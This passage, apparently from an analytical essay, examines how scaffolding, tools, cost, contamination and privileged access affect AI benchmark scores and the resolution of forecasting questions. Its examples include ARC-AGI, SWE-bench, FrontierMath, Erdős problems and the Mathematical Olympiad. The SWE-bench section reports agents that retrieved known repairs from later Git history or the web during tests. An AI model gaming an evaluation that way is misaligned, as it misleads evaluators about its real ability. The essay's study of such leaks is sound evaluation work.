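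The correction step raised the score from 37% to 50%, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without it would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle. He spent six days on the prompts and the script, and used more than a thousand times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier entrants. The 50% score comes from a sample of 100 puzzles and has a standard error of five percentage points. The ARC Prize foundation later scored a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle at 43%.

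Traders on Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* then disagreed about whether the model or Greenblatt's script had solved the puzzles. The text under the headline required a public demonstration of "GPT4 or Claude Opus solving at least 50%". One trader argued that the script had solved them, with GPT-4o as a component, and that a reader of the headline would imagine somebody giving the model a puzzle and getting an answer back. Another replied that no script could have done it without the model. The question's creator agreed with the second trader because the test's public track accepted hybrid systems, and some traders had already bought on that basis. Others wanted the question annulled because people had been forecasting different events under one headline.

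### o3 and the 85% mark

On December 20, 2024, six months after Greenblatt's post, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. ARC Prize had tested o3 at two levels of computing power (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

| Attempts per puzzle | Score on 100 unpublished puzzles | Cost of that run | Score on 400 public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
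| 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 | 82.8% |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 | 91.5% |

The costs are estimates because OpenAI was not yet selling o3, and ARC Prize has revised them as prices for related models appeared. They are about $26 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the more expensive one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The more expensive setting used 172 times the computing power and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of roughly 1.6 points per doubling of computing power.

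ARC Prize did not attribute the result to brute force. It said that no amount of computing power would have got GPT-4 to this level, and that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way earlier models could not. The 75.7% score supports this view better than the 87.5% score, because it used only six attempts. However, OpenAI had trained the tested version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy.

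The foundation's contest, also called the ARC Prize, offered a grand prize for a score of 85%. o3 had passed that mark but could not win, because entries had to run offline on limited hardware and winners had to publish their code. o3 was a closed model that ran on OpenAI's servers. A separate public leaderboard accepted commercial models if the run cost no more than $10,000. o3's cheaper run qualified and took first place there, but it scored below 85%.

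Forecasting questions about the same threshold came out differently:

- Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved to December 20, 2024, the day of the announcement. Its four forecasters had a median of July 2026.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) has nearly the same headline, yet it was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of June 2026.
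- Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* resolved NO for the end of 2024. Its fine print applied a cost limit "roughly in line" with the leaderboard's $10,000, which excluded the 91.5% run and left the 82.8% one.

A trader on the Manifold question admitted to buying too fast, before reading the fine print. The mistake is understandable, because the headline contained a score, a date and a named test, and looked complete. The cost rule was also fairly loose. The question's creator had warned that it was unclear how to apply it to a private model with no public price, which is what o3 turned out to be. This ambiguity didn't affect the outcome, because the expensive run was so far over the limit that no plausible price would have brought it under.

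### What the successor tests count

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The average person scored 60% on it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, which was not the one tested in December, scored 3% at its medium setting, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Contest entries got a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. That is about 42 cents per puzzle, roughly a sixtieth of what o3 had cost at its cheaper setting.

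The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%, so Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved NO on December 5. Less than a week later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored above 50% on the same test. One trader had wondered whether the contest might reopen for it, but the question counted only the prize-winning entry, not commercial models. The NO resolution was correct, but it was weak evidence of how well AI could do the puzzles.

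Contest entrants caught up a year later. The first grand prize went to Yi-Chia Chen, whose system scored 91.25% offline on hidden puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported. Three other teams passed 85%. A Manifold question on whether the foundation would award any part of the grand prize before 2027 seems to have met its condition for YES less than a month before the deadline.

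The cheap systems also used scaffolding. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open model write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This method recognisably descends from Greenblatt's. Much of the remaining work went into compressing a model with 176 billion parameters so that it could run on four modest graphics cards for twelve hours. The contest never measured a model's unaided reasoning, and its limits changed which engineering problems people had to solve.

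ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games that Astra played, measures efficiency differently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, defines the score by the number of actions a player takes to finish each level, compared with people playing the game for the first time. This penalises blind trial and error. But reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the system do not count as actions, so a developer can use any amount of computing power between moves without lowering the score. A separate rule on cost has been unclear. In July 2026 ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that had cost less than $10,000 to run, but every Astra run that the foundation published that autumn cost more than $17,000.

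The dispute over scaffolding also intensified in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the foundation's standard test software. That software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

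Chollet largely accepted the point. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that testers may not use software that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that they may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The table adds later figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

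| Model | Standard software | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of column can change which model ranks first as well as the scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% under the standard software, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the perfect score under the other arrangement.

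Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* shows how awkward this is for a question's author. The question relied on the foundation's verified leaderboard. In April 2026 its creator noticed that an outsider had scored about 80% on the public games by putting a simple piece of software around Claude Opus 4.6. Leading models on their own were then scoring close to zero on the test. The creator leaned towards counting only "relatively plain" models, since otherwise the question would become a race to submit software for verification. A trader objected that nobody could define scaffolding objectively and that the question should follow the leaderboard. But the leaderboard doesn't settle the question, because it has two columns, and Gemini 4 Argon is two tenths of a point short of 50% in one and almost perfect in the other.

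### Humanity's Last Exam with the book open

Scaffolding mostly supplies repeated attempts and memory on ARC-AGI, but the contested help on Humanity's Last Exam is outside information. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released this test in 2025. Its 2,500 questions are at the edge of academic knowledge, on subjects from classics to organic chemistry, and each has a short, checkable answer. Its makers wanted questions that a quick web search would not answer.

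A slower search or a program that does the calculations can help a great deal. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on each question and compares their answers, scored 44.4% with tools.

Suppose a question had asked only, "Will Grok 4 score at least 35% on Humanity's Last Exam?" A resolver could defend YES, because the model scored 38.6% under conditions that its developer described openly, or NO, because people usually sit exams without the internet and the model fell almost ten points short without it. With a threshold of 40%, the resolver would also have to decide whether Grok 4 Heavy counts as Grok 4. Naming xAI as the resolution source would not have settled these questions, because all three scores came from xAI.

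The score without tools is a fair guide to what the model knows and can derive unaided. The score with tools better reflects what a research assistant equipped with the model could do, which most users care about more. The score with tools is also at greater risk of contamination, since the system can search the web.

### OSWorld and the command line

The tools a system is given can also change which skill a test measures. OSWorld, which academic researchers released in 2024, has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as changing a browser setting or tidying a spreadsheet. People complete about 72% of them. The system sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, and the benchmark is meant to test whether it can use a graphical interface as an office worker does.

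But the test computer also has a terminal, a window for typing commands. To sort a spreadsheet, an agent can open the terminal and write a few lines of Python that rewrite the file, without using the "Sort" menu. The scoring program checks the state of the computer at the end, so it accepts the result. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the tasks in 2025 and found that an agent could do about 15% of them with the terminal alone. In about another 30%, it could rely heavily on scripts instead of the graphical interface.

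These shortcuts weaken low scores as evidence more than high ones. An agent with hardly any skill at using menus could score about 45% by completing every task that doesn't need the interface. The best result at the start of 2025 was 24.5%. In a survey at that time, the median forecast for the end of the year was 60%. The final figure was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Even if the winning system took every available shortcut, it must have completed about half of the tasks that do need the interface. The 2025 result is therefore decent evidence of skill at using the interface, though weaker than the headline number suggests.

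Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The first figure matches Anthropic's own result for Claude Opus 4.5, and the second matches a result from the company Simular, whose system makes several complete attempts at a task and uses a model to judge which went best. If those are the sources, the correction came from counting a system that gets several tries, which is a separate issue from the terminal.

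### Tools, attempts and cost

A forecasting question about a score may need separate clauses on scaffolding, tools and computing power, and an author who has covered one of these can easily think the question is complete.

A forecasting question can include a clause listing the permitted tools, such as web search, a program that runs code, a terminal, and any memory that the surrounding software provides. Such a clause would have settled the Grok 4 example. It would have to be unusually detailed to settle the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, because few people would think of a model's access to its own earlier reasoning as a tool.

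**Permitted attempts and selection.** The effect of allowing more attempts depends on how the final answer is chosen. If a system answers each question correctly 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, then in ten attempts it will produce at least one right answer to about 89% of the questions. It scores 89% if the grader gives credit for any right answer among the ten. If it must submit a single answer and cannot tell which of its answers are right, it still scores 20%. Greenblatt's script was somewhere between these cases. It had no access to the answers, but it could use the examples in each puzzle to discard nearly all the failures. It also made three submissions per puzzle, but this made little difference, since with two the score would have been 48%.

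A forecasting question can limit the money, hardware or time an AI system may use. A spending limit is the easiest to understand, but the amount of computing power it buys changes quickly, and a company's internal costs may never become public. Hardware limits, like those in the ARC Prize contest, are more definite but exclude most commercial models. A time limit alone restricts a company much less than it restricts students at the Mathematical Olympiad, who each work alone, because the company can run thousands of agents in parallel, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

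A ban on tools probably would not have ruled out o3's 87.5%, because that score came from making a large number of attempts. A cost limit also would not have separated Astra's two results in the way a reader might expect. At every reasoning setting, the run with OpenAI's software scored higher and cost less, because a model does less unnecessary work when it retains a record of what it was doing.

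### Whether scaffolding is cheating

Some people regard all of this as cheating. Readers of Greenblatt's post argued that most of the general intelligence in the system was his, because he had studied the test and thought of a strategy, then used GPT-4o to carry it out. The script even had separate instructions for puzzles in which the grid changes size. It would fail on puzzles with hexagonal grids until Greenblatt rewrote it, whereas a person would hardly notice the difference.

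Greenblatt answered that selection can only find a correct program if the model has already written one. Nobody could solve these puzzles by drawing 6,000 random Python programs, so GPT-4o must have been getting close to the right rule quite often. The small number of programs is stronger evidence for this than the 50% score, because simple brute-force enumeration could reach up to 50% years before o3, according to ARC Prize. Greenblatt accepted that brute force might solve such puzzles without any interesting learning, but he thought this worry applied much less to his method.

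A broader reply is that people use tools too, as accountants use spreadsheets. This is persuasive when the target is useful work, but if the criterion compares machines with people, both sides need similar equipment. The human testers for ARC-AGI-3 had no scratch pad and could not run code. When ARC Prize let Astra write its own software for each game, it therefore treated the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The same principle counts against the standard software as OpenAI found it in July, because it discarded the model's reasoning after each move, a restriction no human tester faced.

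Users also always use the whole system, never the bare model. OpenAI could fairly make this argument about retained reasoning, which its customers get by default. The argument does not apply to a script that one researcher wrote for one test, or to a setting that costs $4,560 per puzzle.

Chollet's distinction between general settings and software made for the benchmark seems about right, and it is more useful than a ban on scaffolding, which would be nearly impossible to enforce. Some software is still hard to classify, such as the system that won first place in the ARC Prize's 2026 paper track. It gives a model a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. The team developed this for ARC-AGI-3, but a programmer's assistant could use it too. One practical check is to run the software unchanged on an unrelated test. If it helps there, it is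 reasonable to count it as part of the AI. If it doesn't, much of the credit for the score belongs to whoever wrote the software.

Expense is a weaker objection if the forecast is meant to give early warning. Greenblatt complained that the contest's limits hid what was coming, because a method that costs ten times as much as human labour may well cost less a few years later. In December 2024, getting past 85% on the easier puzzles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Two years later, four teams got past 85% on the harder ones for about 42 cents a puzzle. A question with a strict cost cap would have counted only the second result.

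## Leaked test questions and looked-up answers

Contamination can come from a model's training data or from what a system looks up during the test. A result can also mislead when a developer has seen the test in advance, or when people mistake an answer from an old paper for a discovery. Each of these four problems leaves different evidence.

| What happened | How people find out | Effect on a question with a threshold |
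|---|---|---|
| The training data contained test items | The model recites them, solves tasks without the necessary information, or does worse on fresh or altered items | The score rises by an unknown amount and may cross the threshold without the ability |
| The system could reach the answers during the test | Logs of its commands and searches, or a second run without access | The outcome depends on whether the fine print allows lookups |
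| The developer had privileged access to the test | Disclosure, then a comparison with items the developer never had | The threshold may be easier for one company than for its rivals |
| The system retrieved a known answer where people expected a discovery | A search for earlier publications | The answer is correct, so a question that asks only for a solution resolves YES |

How much a leak matters depends on where the threshold is. If a model answers a share c of the items from memory and would solve a share a of the rest, then

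score = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve 60% of a test without memorized answers scores 70% if it has memorized a quarter of the items, which is enough to resolve a forecasting question with a 70% threshold. It would have to memorize three quarters of the items to score 90%.

### A programming test with public solutions

SWE-bench Verified has had trouble with both memorised and looked-up answers. Its 500 tasks come from faults in open-source Python projects that the projects' programmers have since repaired. In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. The programmers' repair replaced one symbol in each of two lines. For each task, the AI system gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests that the system has not seen,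 and the patch has to pass them all. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that nothing else has broken.

Projects like these use Git, software that stores every version of the code with a note on each change. The AI system's copy should contain only versions from before the repair. In 2025, researchers reported that some copies still contained later versions, and that AI agents had found them. An agent could list the notes on all stored changes, including later ones, find the one that mentioned the fault and print the repair. A member of the SWE-bench team called this a classic bug in the code for removing later history, and the team patched it.

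A record of the agent's commands makes such lookups fairly easy to spot. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on public coding benchmarks. In 57% of them the model had found the repair on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it had dug the repair out of the Git history. Testers can cut off the internet, delete the later history and see how far the score falls. (A forecasting question about the Mathematical Olympiad has a similar weakness if its deadline falls after the problems are public.)

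Memorised answers are harder to remove. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test that February. It had audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required the repair to be written in one particular way, such as with a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A further 5.1% had other faults.

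OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task, over 15 turns, to test for memorized material. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair when given a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID number of the Django username task, recited details of its description and the repair. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorized, so the exercise proves that the models had been exposed to some tasks but doesn't measure how much this affected the score.

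The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, although OpenAI considered them almost impossible, provide better evidence of an effect. One of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, which a programmer working on the old code could not have known.

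The flawed tests lower scores and the leaked answers raise them. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the test, so a system without access to leaked answers would probably score no higher than about 84%. In an online reply to OpenAI, SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press said the top score was 93.9%, by an Anthropic model. That leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the flawed tasks. It may have met some of the unstated requirements without leaked answers, for example by giving a function its conventional name, but it is hard to believe that it did so on that many tasks.

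OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly because no model it examined could reproduce a complete fix for any of its tasks from memory. OpenAI later retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some of the hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

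A passing test result can overstate a model's usefulness even when no answer has leaked. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers of software projects whether they would accept models' patches. The acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. They had accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that had actually been merged into the projects.

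### Forecasts of the SWE-bench score

A 2025 forecasting survey by the group AI Digest asked what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be by the end of that year. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* turned this into a market, with AI Digest as the resolution source. The unusually careful fine print excludes systems that have internet access when the human comparison group has none, and systems that submit several attempts and let the grader keep the best. If there is evidence that contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training, has substantially raised performance, scores "will be accordingly adjusted or disqualified".

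According to Epoch AI, the survey's answer was 80.9%, against a median forecast of 88%. That falls in Manifold's range of 75% to 85%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discussed the forecasters' final rankings in January 2026, a month before OpenAI published its audit, so whoever settled the survey did not have the audit's evidence.

The clause would have been awkward to apply afterwards because it contains no method of adjustment. If a resolver had taken OpenAI's 31 suspicious passes as a guide and subtracted the same number from the top score, it would have fallen by 6.2 points to 74.7%, just inside the next range down. But the audit also found tests that reject correct repairs, and correcting for those would have raised the score again. Disqualification would have been even more disruptive, because all the models OpenAI probed had memorised something, and a strict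 resolver might have had no leading score left to use.

Other forecasting questions about the same test do not address the problem. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* relies on scores that developers announce, provided they use the standard method. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* accepts a paper or a leaderboard entry as evidence and does not limit computing power. Its background text suggests that a score of 95% would mean an agent close to, or better than, a strong human engineer at everyday repairs.

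To score 95%, a system can fail at most 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. Better engineering helps little when a requirement is unstated, so at this threshold knowledge of the hidden tests may matter more than the skill the question was meant to measure. With a threshold of 70%, a system could have failed every flawed task and still reached it.

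### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private, which protected them from ordinary leaks. But OpenAI had commissioned and owned the original 300 problems, and it had access to most of the statements and solutions. Epoch AI held back the solutions to about 50.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only around the time the company announced o3's results in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

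By the formula above, a model that could solve 2% of the problems without having seen the answers would score 24% if it had memorized the answers to about 22% of them. OpenAI had the answers to far more than 22%, so the arithmetic does not rule out a leak. The 50 problems whose solutions were withheld offer a better check, because a model trained on the other answers should do noticeably worse on them. But a score of 40% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so this check could easily miss a leak worth five or ten points.

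The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The low score is weak evidence of training on the answers, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, it used less computing power, and the two sets of problems were only partly the same.

A developer can also benefit without training on any test problems. If its staff know what the problems look like, they can choose more suitable training material, and if they can score models privately, they can choose the version that does best.

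The 2025 survey also had a question on the best FrontierMath score. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Unequal access does limited harm to a question about the best score from any developer, as long as readers remember that the score may overstate one developer's ability. It does much more harm to a question about which company will lead, because the companies did not prepare under the same conditions. A question writer could count only the problems with withheld solutions, but with 50 problems a lead of a few points would mean very little.

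### Whether a leak explains the score

A model's exposure to some test items is not evidence that it owes its score to them. Press (2026) argues that the first models tested on SWE-bench had not memorised the answers, because they scored close to zero. The repairs were already public then, so this is a good argument against the view that exposure alone is enough to pass. It is less persuasive about recent models, which may retain much more of their training data, and that data can include years of public discussion of the benchmark.

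Researchers have tried to separate memory from skill by withholding information that a model would need if it hadn't memorized the answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a description of a bug but none of the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on tasks from projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests memorization, but the models also did fairly well on the outside projects, so much of their success probably came from clues in the descriptions and general familiarity with how programmers name and arrange files.

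Other researchers left the code available and compared models' repairs across benchmarks. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) cites earlier results of this kind, in which performance fell by up to 47 points on projects in other programming languages, such as C#. This comparison is weaker evidence of memorization, because a change of language can make the task harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

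Anthropic filtered the results of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that scored 93.9%, for memorized answers. *SWE-bench*, a summary of the method, describes how a Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory. The Claude model treated distinctive comments and long stretches of identical code as signs of memory, but not overlaps that any competent programmer would produce. If the filter flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. Anthropic repeated the comparison with stricter and looser cut-offs, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models at every cut-off.

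This is decent evidence that memory does not explain the new model's lead. It is weaker evidence that memory did not inflate the 93.9% score, partly because a model can remember what a hidden test requires and still write the patch in its own way.

Anthropic also wrote variants of 100 items from CharXiv Reasoning, a test on charts from scientific papers. Most of the test's questions and answers had turned up in the company's training data. Anthropic gave both versions of the 100 items to several models. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the company's analysis, reports that all of them did slightly better on the variants, whereas models reciting memorized answers should have done worse. Anthropic left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because a large fraction of its images had leaked and equivalent new ones were hard to make.

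### Bryan Caplan's exams

In 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, ran a simpler check with an exam that no model could have seen. ChatGPT had got a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and Caplan had a bet with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, who expected much better results within a few years.

*AI Bet!* gives the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each, and will grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance. If he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an earlier one. The bet is canceled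 if more than four exams are thrown out.

Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A, and would have come fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that the most natural explanation was that his own blog post about the exam was in the new model's training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him that there was no new training data. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded a separate attempt and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that the model could win him the bet.

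Caplan then gave GPT-4 the midterm for a course he had never taught before, so there was no earlier exam of his that the model could have learned from. That April, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

GPT-4 got 82% of the marks on the second exam, up from 73% on the first. If leaked answers had produced the first A, the second score should have been much lower, so the absence of a drop is strong evidence against Caplan's original suspicion. The improvement means little, because the exams differed and Caplan knew that he was grading a machine. Some questions are about Caplan's published arguments, which GPT-4 may well have read, but that is hardly contamination, since a student who had done the reading would know them too.

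Caplan admitted that he had badly misjudged the technology, but he did not concede the bet and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right if an AI gets an A on nine out of ten of his exams, because it would then have an 89% chance of getting As on at least five out of six. If it gets an A on only eight out of ten, that chance falls to 66%.

The deadline is still more than two years away. In February 2025, a market listed alongside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. The bet must use his six most recent midterms, which gives some protection against leaks, but less if he keeps posting his exams and model answers online before the bet is settled.

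### Old solutions and a new disproof

Exam questions are expected to have known answers, but a solution to an open mathematical problem may be interesting only if it is new. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and nobody had a complete record of which ones had been solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and his website became the usual place to check a problem's status.

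In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the site's open problems into ChatGPT, which found a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine others and partial solutions to 11 more. Sellke wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further and announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

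Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site meant only that Bloom himself knew of no solution. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher who had promoted the work, later wrote in a statement Marcus reproduces that it was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own". His point was that the model could help researchers find their way through existing knowledge.

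That help is useful. AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" in the months that followed, mostly through literature searches, though in many cases the models had combined existing theorems into an argument that nobody had published. A forecasting question based on the site's labels would count all of these alike, even though ten problems could change from "open" to "solved" in a week without any new mathematics.

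The unit distance problem is number 90 on Bloom's list. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an 18-page proof, which nine outside mathematicians verified. The model could not have looked up the disproof, because no earlier one existed.

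The proof did rely on a deep theorem that others had proved, as human proofs usually do. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), that theorem was the main reason a later version in the proof language Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but such a check would not have prevented the mistake of October 2025, because the ten solutions GPT-5 found were presumably correct too. Somebody who knows the subject still has to search for an earlier proof.

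Epoch AI's new benchmark tries to prevent models from using leaked or looked-up answers. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult. None had a known solution in August 2026, so models trained only on earlier data cannot have memorised one. The models work without internet access, using an offline collection of papers, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the official run, and the other four models solved none.

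Someone could still discover that an old paper already settled one of the problems, but that is less likely for famous problems than for the obscure ones GPT-5 looked up. Later models will probably train on the published solutions. Epoch AI says it can then drop the problems solved before a model's training cut-off and compare all the models on the rest.

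## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets new problems every July, so neither people nor machines can have memorised the solutions before the exam. Each country sends up to six school students, who work alone on three problems for four and a half hours on each of two days. Graders give each written proof up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold medals, so the score needed for gold depends on how well the students do. It was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

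The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal seems ideal for a forecasting question because the contest is famous and difficult, and outsiders grade it on a known date. In July 2025, two AI companies reported scores at the gold threshold. One Manifold question resolved NO within days, while another apparently resolved YES. A Polymarket contract that would pay out if an AI won gold ended up trading at a tenth of a cent.

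### The Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize

Several of these questions borrowed their rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by researchers who work with the proof language Lean. They wanted a "formal-to-formal" contest, in which the AI receives each problem as a statement in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. A computer must be able to check the proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a student's solution, and an incomplete proof earns nothing. Like the students, the AI gets four and a half hours for each set of three problems. It can use unlimited computing power but not the internet. Its developers must publish the code before the first day of the Olympiad, in a form that others can easily rerun.

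The rules suited the AI of the time. Language models could write something that looked like a proof but contained a mistake only an expert would find. A proof written in Lean can be checked without an expert. Publishing the code beforehand also stops developers from adjusting a system after they have seen the problems. But the rules were only a preliminary proposal, and a participant in a July 2025 discussion noted that nobody had ever made them official (Lean community, 2025).

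The trading firm XTX Markets launched the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in 2023. The grand prize of $5 million is for the first publicly shared model to reach the gold standard in an approved competition. The prize's organisers must approve the competition, but it need not be the Olympiad itself.

### Forecasts of a gold medal by 2025

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for an event on which their predictions differed and settled on the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted the following February, Christiano put the chance below 8% that an AI built before the contest and working under the Grand Challenge's time limits would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. He disliked the open-source rule, calling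 it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could keep a proposition from counting as true even when the technical ability existed.

Christiano's post deals in credibility, not money. If the event happens, observers should shift their trust between the two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and likewise if it doesn't:

- gold medal: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2
- no gold medal: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1

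A gold medal would therefore double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, while four years without one would raise Christiano's by about a tenth. Christiano later softened this claim because neither had thought about the question for long.

He was more confident in his forecast of a narrower event, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year. To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, he set a rule in advance. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

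Christiano thought medals were a noisier measure, because some Olympiad problems can be solved by mechanical methods and an AI would have four chances at a lucky set of problems. A commenter who had been on the jury of a similar competition gave the 2015 Olympiad as an example. Five of its problems were of kinds that a dedicated program might solve, so it could score 35 points while being far from able to solve the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

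Other forecasters were also sceptical. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. By Christiano's arithmetic, a gold medal would multiply the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by about 3.7, though a single event is weak evidence about two groups. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a series of median forecasts in which the expected year of the first gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

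### One point short in 2024

Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in its own language. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold.

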